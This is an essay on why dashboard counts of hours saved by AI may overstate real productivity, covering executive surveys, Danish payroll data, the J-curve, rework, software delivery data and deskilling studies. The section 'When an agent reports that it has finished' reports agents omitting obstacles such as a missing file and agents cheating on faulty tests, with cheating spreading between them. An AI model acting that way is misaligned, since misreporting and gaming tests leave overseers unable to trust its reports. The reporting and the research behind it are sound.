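Surveys of executives can cover a whole firm. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels that central banks run. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee.

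The 89% of firms that reported no effect include some that don't use AI. Even if every firm that reported an effect was a user, about five in six users saw none. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, and it came from roughly one firm in nine.

Executives could choose between no impact, a change of less than 5% and a change of more than 5%, which the researchers counted as 0%, 2.5% and 7.5%. Someone running the imaginary company whose output rose by 0.35% might well have chosen "no impact". The 89% is therefore a better measure of how many executives noticed an effect than of how many firms had one. Yotzov and colleagues point out that executives in these panels are good at forecasting their own sales and employment, but judging how much of a year's sales to credit to AI is harder.

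The executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Americans were the most optimistic about productivity, at 2.3%, followed by the British at 1.9%, while Germans and Australians expected 0.9%. American employees expected a productivity gain of only 0.9%, but they also expected AI to create jobs at their firms, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

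A second survey shows how much estimates of AI's effect on productivity depend on the question asked. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, how much AI had changed output per worker, revenue and employment. They then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get a second measure, the implied gain in productivity.

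| Average gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The paper calls this a gap between perceived and measured productivity, but the implied figure also comes from the executives' own answers, not their accounts. The same people gave a bigger number when asked about productivity than when asked about money. Both answers may be right if AI improved quality in ways that customers had not yet paid for, or if the extra output had not yet sold. Baslandze and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Executives may instead repeat the figures on their AI dashboards when asked about productivity, and think of their books only when asked about revenue. In 2025 the median executive reported no gain on either measure.

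The survey also gives a reason to doubt that hours saved are the right thing to count. The implied gains were most closely associated with firms that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers better, rather than to cut costs. This is only a correlation, but a dashboard of hours saved would do little to identify such projects.

### Saved time and payrolls in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about AI in late 2024 and compared their answers with official records of their pay. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They compared how earnings and hours had changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who did not use chatbots.

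An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, however, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' earnings or recorded hours, even among people who used them every day or reported large gains. The latest results rule out average effects above 2%. Employment and wage bills had not changed any differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

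On average, Danish employers had not turned the saved hours into lower staff costs. The researchers could not tell whether employers sold more, because the company revenue data end in 2022.

The time savings could be real even though earnings stayed flat. If workers received a quarter of a 3% gain as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 0.75%, which is too small for the study to rule out. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but there were too few of them to affect the average.

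Some of the saved time probably went to work that AI had created. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks at workplaces that promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% at workplaces that did not. These tasks included drafting material with AI, reviewing its output and writing policies for its use.

### The productivity J-curve

Supporters of AI spending can reasonably reply to these results that a major new technology can make firms look less productive before it makes them more productive, because staff have to learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, after the shape of a line that dips and then climbs.

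Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each handle 100 cases a year. AI makes them 3% faster, but in the first year four of them stop handling cases to redesign procedures and train the others. The remaining 96 handle 9,888 cases, so the firm's output per employee falls by about 1%, even though the time savings shown on its dashboard are accurate. In the second year all 100 handle cases again, and the new procedures have made them 6% faster than they were originally, so they handle 10,600 cases.

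Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe this as partly an accounting failure. The firm's figures include the wages of the four employees but not the value of the procedures they created. Later the error reverses, because the procedures raise output but nobody counts them as an input. They estimated that correcting for such hidden investment in computing would put American total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

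Computers are the usual precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Fortune (2026) presented the survey of 6,000 executives as a new version of Solow's paradox.

There is less evidence from individual firms. In a 2025 paper, Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data to study AI in American manufacturing between 2017 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, with the losses concentrated among older businesses. Among companies that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this result leaves out companies that closed, which may include the ones AI hurt most. Factories also have to change more to use industrial AI than offices do to use a chatbot, so both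 the early losses and the later gains may be smaller in offices.

Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark was in the trough of a J-curve, because employers had invested heavily in training and oversight without any visible result. Their evidence fits that reading, but they have no data on output and so cannot tell whether there was a trough. Most executives in the four-country survey who saw any effect on productivity reported a gain rather than a trough. The benefits and the costs of reorganising could have cancelled out.

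A small amount of reorganising could explain the gap between finance executives' two answers. The gap for 2025 was 1.2 percentage points, and 1.2% of a 40-hour week is about half an hour. If employees spent that long each week learning the tools and changing procedures, it could account for the missing gain. The median firm in the survey spent only about $2,000 on AI that year, so most of what firms put into reorganising would have to be staff time, which companies rarely record.

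### Telling a J-curve from a bad metric

At first, a J-curve looks like an inflated count of hours saved, because in both cases the dashboard shows a gain that doesn't appear in the accounts. A company should be able to tell them apart by looking more closely. If staff are reorganising their work, it should find them spending time on training and new procedures. If a slower stage is holding up the work, as with the drafters and their lawyer, it should find a growing queue there. If it finds neither, and cannot point to better quality or shorter working days, the hours probably were not saved.

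It also matters whether the extra work is temporary. A company writes its rules for using AI once and revises them occasionally, but if someone has to check every draft, the checking continues for as long as the company uses the tool. Only temporary work can produce a J-curve. The new tasks in Denmark included both kinds, and the study does not show which took more time.

Comparing firms would also help. If the J-curve explains the missing output, the firms that put the most into reorganising should fall behind at first and later overtake the rest. If the dashboards are wrong, there is no reason to expect those firms to pull ahead. Researchers would need several years of output data for firms with known AI investments, which neither the Danish study nor the executive surveys have.

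The 1.8% productivity gain that the finance executives reported for 2025 matches the implied gain they expected for 2026, and Baslandze and colleagues found a similar match in each of the four sectors they examined. The researchers suggest that productivity gains in one year may show up as revenue in the next. If executives look back on 2026 and again report a large gain in productivity but only 0.6% in revenue per worker, a delay will be a much less plausible explanation. A company can apply the same test to itself by writing down when it expects a gain and how large it should be. Otherwise it can keep using the J-curve to excuse disappointing results.

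National productivity statistics may already reflect gains from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas wrote that the gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in aggregate data, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures. National productivity can rise for many other reasons, though, and even a rise caused by AI would not show which companies' dashboards were accurate.

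Firms in the British survey estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, according to the Bank of England's report of November 2026, quoted in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026). The figure from the previous winter was no higher than 0.29%, so the estimated gain has grown, consistent with the J-curve. But British executives had forecast a gain of 1.9% over the following three years, or about 0.6 percentage points a year at a steady pace, and the estimate has risen by only about 0.2 points in a little under a year. Firms would need most of the gain to come in the last two years to meet the forecast.

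## Do the metrics hide errors and rework?

Some of the hours that disappear between the dashboard and the company's output may go into correcting what AI systems produce. A company can estimate how many by keeping an account of net hours saved:

net hours saved = gross hours saved − prompting, checking and repair by the user − checking and repair by colleagues − time lost by customers.

### What the dashboard leaves out

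The imaginary company's assistant wrote 60,000 drafts, and the dashboard counted each as saving ten minutes. Suppose users spend five minutes prompting for and checking each draft, and one draft in ten takes colleagues 25 minutes to repair. Suppose also that one draft in a hundred misleads a customer, who spends half an hour complaining, and that customer-service staff spend another half-hour handling the complaint.

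| Entry | Hours | Who bears the cost | On the dashboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross hours saved | 10,000 | | Yes |
| Prompting and checking by users | −5,000 | The users' own department | No |
| Repair by colleagues | −2,500 | Other departments | No |
| Handling complaints | −300 | Customer service | No |
| Customers' own time | −300 | Customers | No |
| Net hours saved | 1,900 | | No |

The department that uses the assistant gets credit for all 10,000 hours but bears only the time its own users spend. Other departments lose 2,800 hours, and no company budget includes the 300 hours that customers lose. The manager best placed to stop the waste therefore has little reason to look for it. If colleagues had to repair one draft in five, the company would lose 600 hours overall, but the dashboard would still show 10,000 saved. The dashboard total would rise if colleagues used the assistant for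 the repairs.

The company could also subtract too much. If it got its ten minutes by timing the whole task with and without the assistant, the figure already accounts for the user's prompting and checking. Colleagues also had to repair drafts before AI. If they used to spend 25 minutes on one draft in twenty, only half of the 2,500 hours is new, and the net saving rises to 3,150 hours.

### Surveys of rework

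BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* gives the best-known estimate of how much time colleagues lose to poor AI-generated work. BetterUp, which sells a staff-development platform, worked with Stanford's Social Media Lab to survey 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in September 2025 about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. In the previous month 40% had received some, and those recipients put the average time to deal with each instance at 1 hour 51 minutes. They also estimated that 15.4% of all the work they received was workslop, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time.

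BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. This is probably too high, because it counts all the time that recipients spend as a loss. BetterUp also reports that dealing with an instance takes only about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work, which implies that the sender would have needed about 91 minutes. If the sender instead spends ten minutes with an AI tool and the recipient spends 111 minutes fixing the result, a dashboard could credit the sender with 81 minutes saved, even though the company has lost 30. On that basis, the annual cost would be closer to $2.4 million.

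Recipients also have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and may blame AI for work that would have been poor without it. Most workslop is sent between colleagues of similar rank, but 18% goes from staff to their managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. An hour of a manager's time usually costs the company more than the hour the employee saved.

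Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, published in January 2026, comes closer to a full account. Workday sells human resources and finance software. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for the report in November 2025, half of them directors or above. All worked at companies with at least $100 million in revenue and were using AI or exposed to it in their daily work. They estimated how many hours AI saved them each week, and how many they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they received from others. The time spent dealing with poor output equaled 37% of the time saved.

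At Workday's 37% rate, a person who saves five hours a week would lose nearly two to other people's AI output and keep about three. Workday calls this loss an "AI tax". It is large, but the survey average is still a net gain. The estimate does not separately count the time users spend checking their own output, which they may or may not have subtracted when they reported their savings. It also relies on memory, and METR's 2025 trial found that developers could believe AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If Workday's respondents remembered their repair time correctly but reported twice the time they actually saved, the true share lost would be 74%.

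Workday's other headline figure, that only 14% of employees consistently get a net benefit from AI, may exclude some people who save time overall. Workday sorted people into four groups by whether they saved much or little time and whether they spent much or little time on repairs. The 14% appears to be the group with high savings and low repairs. Someone who saved six hours and spent four on repairs would be two hours ahead but still fall outside that group.

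There is less evidence about time spent supervising AI. *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026) describes employees making sure that AI does its job properly. Workday reports that 77% of its most overburdened group of AI users check AI output more rigorously than human work, but elsewhere in the same report it says they check it with "the same or more rigor". The difference matters because an employee who checks AI and human drafts equally carefully has no extra work per draft.

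Workday has an interest in its proposed remedy of more training and redesigned jobs, and BetterUp sells help with the problem it measured. Their surveys are good evidence that rework is common, but much weaker evidence of how much time it takes. A company would do better to check a sample of its own documents than to subtract 37% from the hours saved on its dashboard.

### More code, more review

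Software companies' systems record every change to the code, how long it waited for review and whether it caused a failure, so the companies don't have to rely on memory. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports how these records changed with AI use. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code.

| Measure | Change with AI, 2025 data | Change with AI, 2026 data |
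|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not measured | +242.7% |

A company that tracked only completed tasks would see a third more work getting done. But more work also brings more bugs, so bugs per task are a fairer guide to quality. Based on Faros's figures, bugs per task fell by about 10% in 2025 (1.09 ÷ 1.21) and rose by about 15% in 2026 (1.54 ÷ 1.337). By this measure, quality worsened in 2026, but by much less than the 54% rise in bugs would imply.

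Review time, which rose to more than five times its previous level, normally includes the time a change spends waiting for somebody to look at it. The increase is good evidence of a queue, like the one that built up at the lawyer's desk, but it doesn't mean that reviewers work five times as long, and a company can't subtract it from hours saved.

The incident figure is harder to believe. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a blog post about a report by Google's DORA programme, cites almost the same rise in incidents per pull request, 242%, and probably draws on the same data. It also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, but Faros found that each developer merged more of them. The two increases must come from different teams or different ways of averaging. Faros also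 sells tools for finding problems of this kind, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in ways that affect their failure rates.

DORA's own research relies mostly on surveys, but the questions are about specific events. RedMonk (2025) explains two of DORA's measures. The change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code to users) that fail. The rework rate is the share that are unplanned and made in response to a problem in the live system. Measuring rework separately is useful because an emergency fix is itself a deployment. A team that releases ten changes and then five repairs has made 15 deployments, so by a simple count it would look 50% more productive than a team that got all ten right.

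In 2025, DORA found that teams using more AI delivered more software, but also had more failed changes, more rework and slower recovery from problems, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget about the gain in delivery: "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

A small rise in the failure rate can be worth accepting. DORA's 2026 model of the return on AI assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, according to 7ynk3r. Suppose a team with those rates goes from releasing 100 changes a month to 116, in line with Faros's figure for pull requests. Failures rise from five to seven, and successful changes from 95 to 109. The team is better off unless each extra failure does enough harm to cancel the benefit of seven successful changes. That seems unlikely for a small website but plausible for a payments system.

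Other data suggest that results vary a lot between companies. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports in *AI in engineering* that AI now writes more than half of the code developers merge, and that developers say they save more time every quarter. It also found that code became easier to maintain, while developers became less confident in changing it. Many companies' change failure rates rose or fell by as much as three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX concluded that AI had amplified this volatility but had not created it.

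Many companies' metrics would not capture any of this. *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) reports a survey by the engineering publication LeadDev in which 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, although 57% thought this was ineffective. Ankit Jain, a founder quoted in the article, points out that tokens are cheap to generate but expensive for people to review. A company that rewards token use therefore rewards whoever produces the code and leaves the expensive work to the reviewers.

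### How a good average hides failed tasks

A company that grades AI output directly can still get a misleading number if it reports only the average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

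In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output from these two models if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who trusted that finding would have had to correct other documents as well.

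Hong (2026) reported in a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that the best average had risen to about 82%, but that still no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten only about 14% of the time. Even with a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, it would fail nearly one task in five.

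The average is still useful. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements may take less time to finish than one that meets 65%, and finishing either may be quicker than starting from nothing. Any time saved depends on how long it takes to find and fix what is wrong, which the grade doesn't measure.

Models can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 85.8% of the groups.

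If wrong answers were spread at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because they tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six recorded attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A company that ran a model twice and compared the answers would therefore catch many of the occasional errors but few of the repeated ones.

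Models fail less often in ordinary work than on the benchmark, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an office that handles only text should see fewer mistakes. People made mistakes too, getting 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try. But when a model failed on a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss such errors.

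Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 invoices and gets 97% right. The dashboard may record 970 successes, but nobody knows which 30 invoices are wrong. To find them, somebody has to check all 1,000, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, and most of that time is spent on invoices that were correct.

### When an agent reports that it has finished

A count of completed tasks is even less reliable if it depends on AI agents' reports on their own work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

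An agent reconciling a year's accounts might find no file for October. If it reconciles the other 11 months and reports the task as finished, the dashboard shows one more completed task. If it mentions the missing file, somebody may record the task as incomplete, even though that report is much more useful to the company. Leaving out the missing file also makes the problem more expensive to fix, because an accountant may not discover it until months later, when the figures don't add up.

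Automated tests can reveal some hidden errors, but agents can pass a test without doing the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

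When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to that added sentence. When it was included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and when it was left out, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. The tests were the same in both cases, so telling agents what would be accepted was enough to make more of them treat passing the tests as the target.

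Cheating then spread. About 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If a company gave each group 100 such problems and counted the code that passed, the first group would score about 94 and the second about four.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more when the record had not already marked a cheat as accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after a second warning.

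These results don't show how often agents cheat in companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every problem contained a faulty test, and many of the results come from a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Behavior also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company can measure cheating in its own systems by planting a few tasks that nobody can complete honestly and counting how many the agents report as finished.

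### When speed and quality rise together

Work can get faster without getting worse. In *Generative AI at Work*, economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

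Problems resolved per hour is a much better measure than hours saved because it includes the time workers spend reading suggestions and rejecting bad ones. It would still leave out repairs that someone else has to make, so the improvement in quality is important evidence that the gain was real.

In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who used ChatGPT for short writing tasks finished about 40% faster, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. In the British trade department's small test of Copilot, users also summarised reports faster and more accurately. In these settings, a person read the output before passing it on and could judge it quickly. The evidence from software is less favourable, partly because a reviewer can read a change to the code and still not know whether it will fail in use.

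Checking may also take less work as models improve. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 answered 49.7% of question groups with full consistency, and Fable 5.2 answered 73.7%. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects from start to finish, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

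A company gets the full benefit of fewer errors only when it can stop checking for them. Suppose checking one of the 1,000 invoices takes two minutes and catches any mistake, which then takes ten minutes to fix. An uncaught mistake adds two hours of work later.

| Share of invoices with an error | Cost of checking all of them | Cost of checking none |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38 hours | 60 hours |
| 2% | 37 hours | 40 hours |
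| 1% | 35 hours | 20 hours |

If errors fall from 3% to 2%, the company should keep checking, and it saves less than two hours. At 1%, it should stop checking, and the total time lost to checking and errors drops to 20 hours. A manager who sees no benefit from a better model may be just short of the point where checking can stop. This holds only if no single error can do great damage, since one disastrous payment could cost more than years of checking.

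Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to find. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. If the remaining errors in the invoices took four minutes to find instead of two, checking all 1,000 at an error rate of 3% would take 72 hours, and the company would be better off letting 30 mistakes through. Its dashboard would then show more hours saved, because nobody was spending time on checks.

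## Do the metrics hide a loss of skill?

Checking AI output only works if the checker can still spot errors. In the invoice example, the AI system got 30 of 1,000 invoices wrong. Suppose a clerk who has handled invoices for years catches 24 of them, so 99.4% go out correct. After two years of mostly clicking "approve", the clerk catches only 15, and 98.5% go out correct. The number of bad invoices sent out has more than doubled, from six to 15, but the accuracy figure on the dashboard has fallen by less than one percentage point. The clerk may also be approving invoices faster, which would raise the hours saved. The company would probably notice the loss of skill only if the system broke down and the clerk had to work alone, or if one of the missed errors was expensive.

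Deskilling is a fall in people's ability to do a task unaided, or a failure to acquire that ability, because a machine does the task. Dashboards measure what people and AI systems produce together, so a good system can hide a person's declining skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the data that companies collect on AI adoption, which show far more about how people use the skills they already have than about whether newcomers are gaining any. The paper presents this as a measurement problem and does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

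### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that automation erodes people's skills is older than office AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

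Manual skills fade without practice, and people are slow to recall knowledge they seldom use. But operators of automated systems usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when lack of practice has left them with less. Monitoring the system is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the system because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

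The first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by running plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of the time were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training. A manager who looked only at how rarely people stepped in would be tempted to cut that training.

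Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, with few data, and offices differ from power stations. An accountant whose AI system fails can often wait an hour for it to come back. Bainbridge accepted that a process should shut down automatically when that is easy and cheap. In an office, unaided skill probably matters less for handling emergencies than for catching errors that set off no alarm.

### Decay, missed learning and unused judgement

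People can lose out on skill in several ways, and a company would need a different comparison to detect each of them.

| What happens | Who is most at risk | What a company would have to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decays | Experienced staff who stop practising | Their unaided work now and before AI |
| Skill is never acquired | Newcomers who have always had AI | Their unaided work and that of earlier newcomers at the same stage |
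| Judgement goes unused | Anyone who accepts output without thinking | The errors they catch in normal work and when asked to look carefully |

An experienced tax adviser who approves AI-written returns without reading them properly could start doing so tomorrow, but a trainee who has never prepared a return would first have to learn how to check one, which might take years.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

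Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because clinics already measure how well each doctor performs the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The system was on some days and off others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors worked without it.

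| Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided examinations has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The table also shows how a metric could hide this fall. A manager who compared examinations with and without AI in the same months would credit the system with a gain of 2.9 points. But detection with the system was 3.1 points lower than before AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for the mix of patients and doctors. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of these systems may have overstated the benefit in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group had got worse.

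The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. The workload may have risen less than the number of examinations, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. But those patients may have differed in ways the study did not record.

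Osmani also asked whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits. Changed habits seem more likely. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less when AI was searching alongside them. A doctor used to waiting for the system to mark a growth may search less thoroughly when it is off.

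A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The rate for experienced doctors barely changed, going from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% after removal, but most of that remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients. They found no lasting loss or improvement in skill.

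Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after AI had been withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Any deskilling may therefore be temporary. A temporary decline could still affect patients examined on days without AI, but it would be much easier to correct than a lost skill.

The Norwegian trial is inconclusive. Its result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, they had no reason to become dependent on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues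 themselves call hypothesis-generating.

### Programmers learning something new

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can test this with a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

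Programmers using AI took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the quiz, AI users scored about 50% and the others about 65%, according to The Decoder. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to catch mistakes in AI-written code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them more. A count of completed tasks would have favoured AI. Every AI user finished both tasks, while four of the 26 others ran out of time on the second.

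Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
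| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

A manager who saw only the times would want everyone to copy the first group. Two other groups both took 22 minutes, but one scored nearly twice as well on the quiz, so the manager could not tell from the times who had learned more. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

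The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show what people would have remembered a month later. The assistant was a chat tool built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more, because users spend less time working out what to ask, but they did not test this. A company might reasonably decide that its programmers no longer need to know Trio, but it would be taking a bigger risk if they could no longer find a bug.

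*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with more people and simpler work. Online participants solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was removed without warning before the last three. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the last problems, compared with 74% for the rest. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying AI answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an ability test at the start, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

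In the repeat, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some of the effect may come from annoyance at losing the assistant, and an employee who needs to get the job done might try harder.

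### Customer-support workers during AI outages

The best evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from the call-centre assistant that raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, and *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used these outages to see how staff performed without it. If workers had been relying on the suggestions without learning from them, they should have slowed down again during the outages.

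During outages of the AI assistant, workers still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was small for workers who had used the assistant for one month and clear for those who had used it for three. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved, while those who usually ignored them were no faster during outages than before.

During AI outages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long each chat lasted, so they could not tell whether the worker solved the problem. Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The estimated improvement was larger during outages than at other times, which would be odd if the chats were comparable. The result is good evidence that these workers did not become helpless without AI, but weaker evidence of how much they learned.

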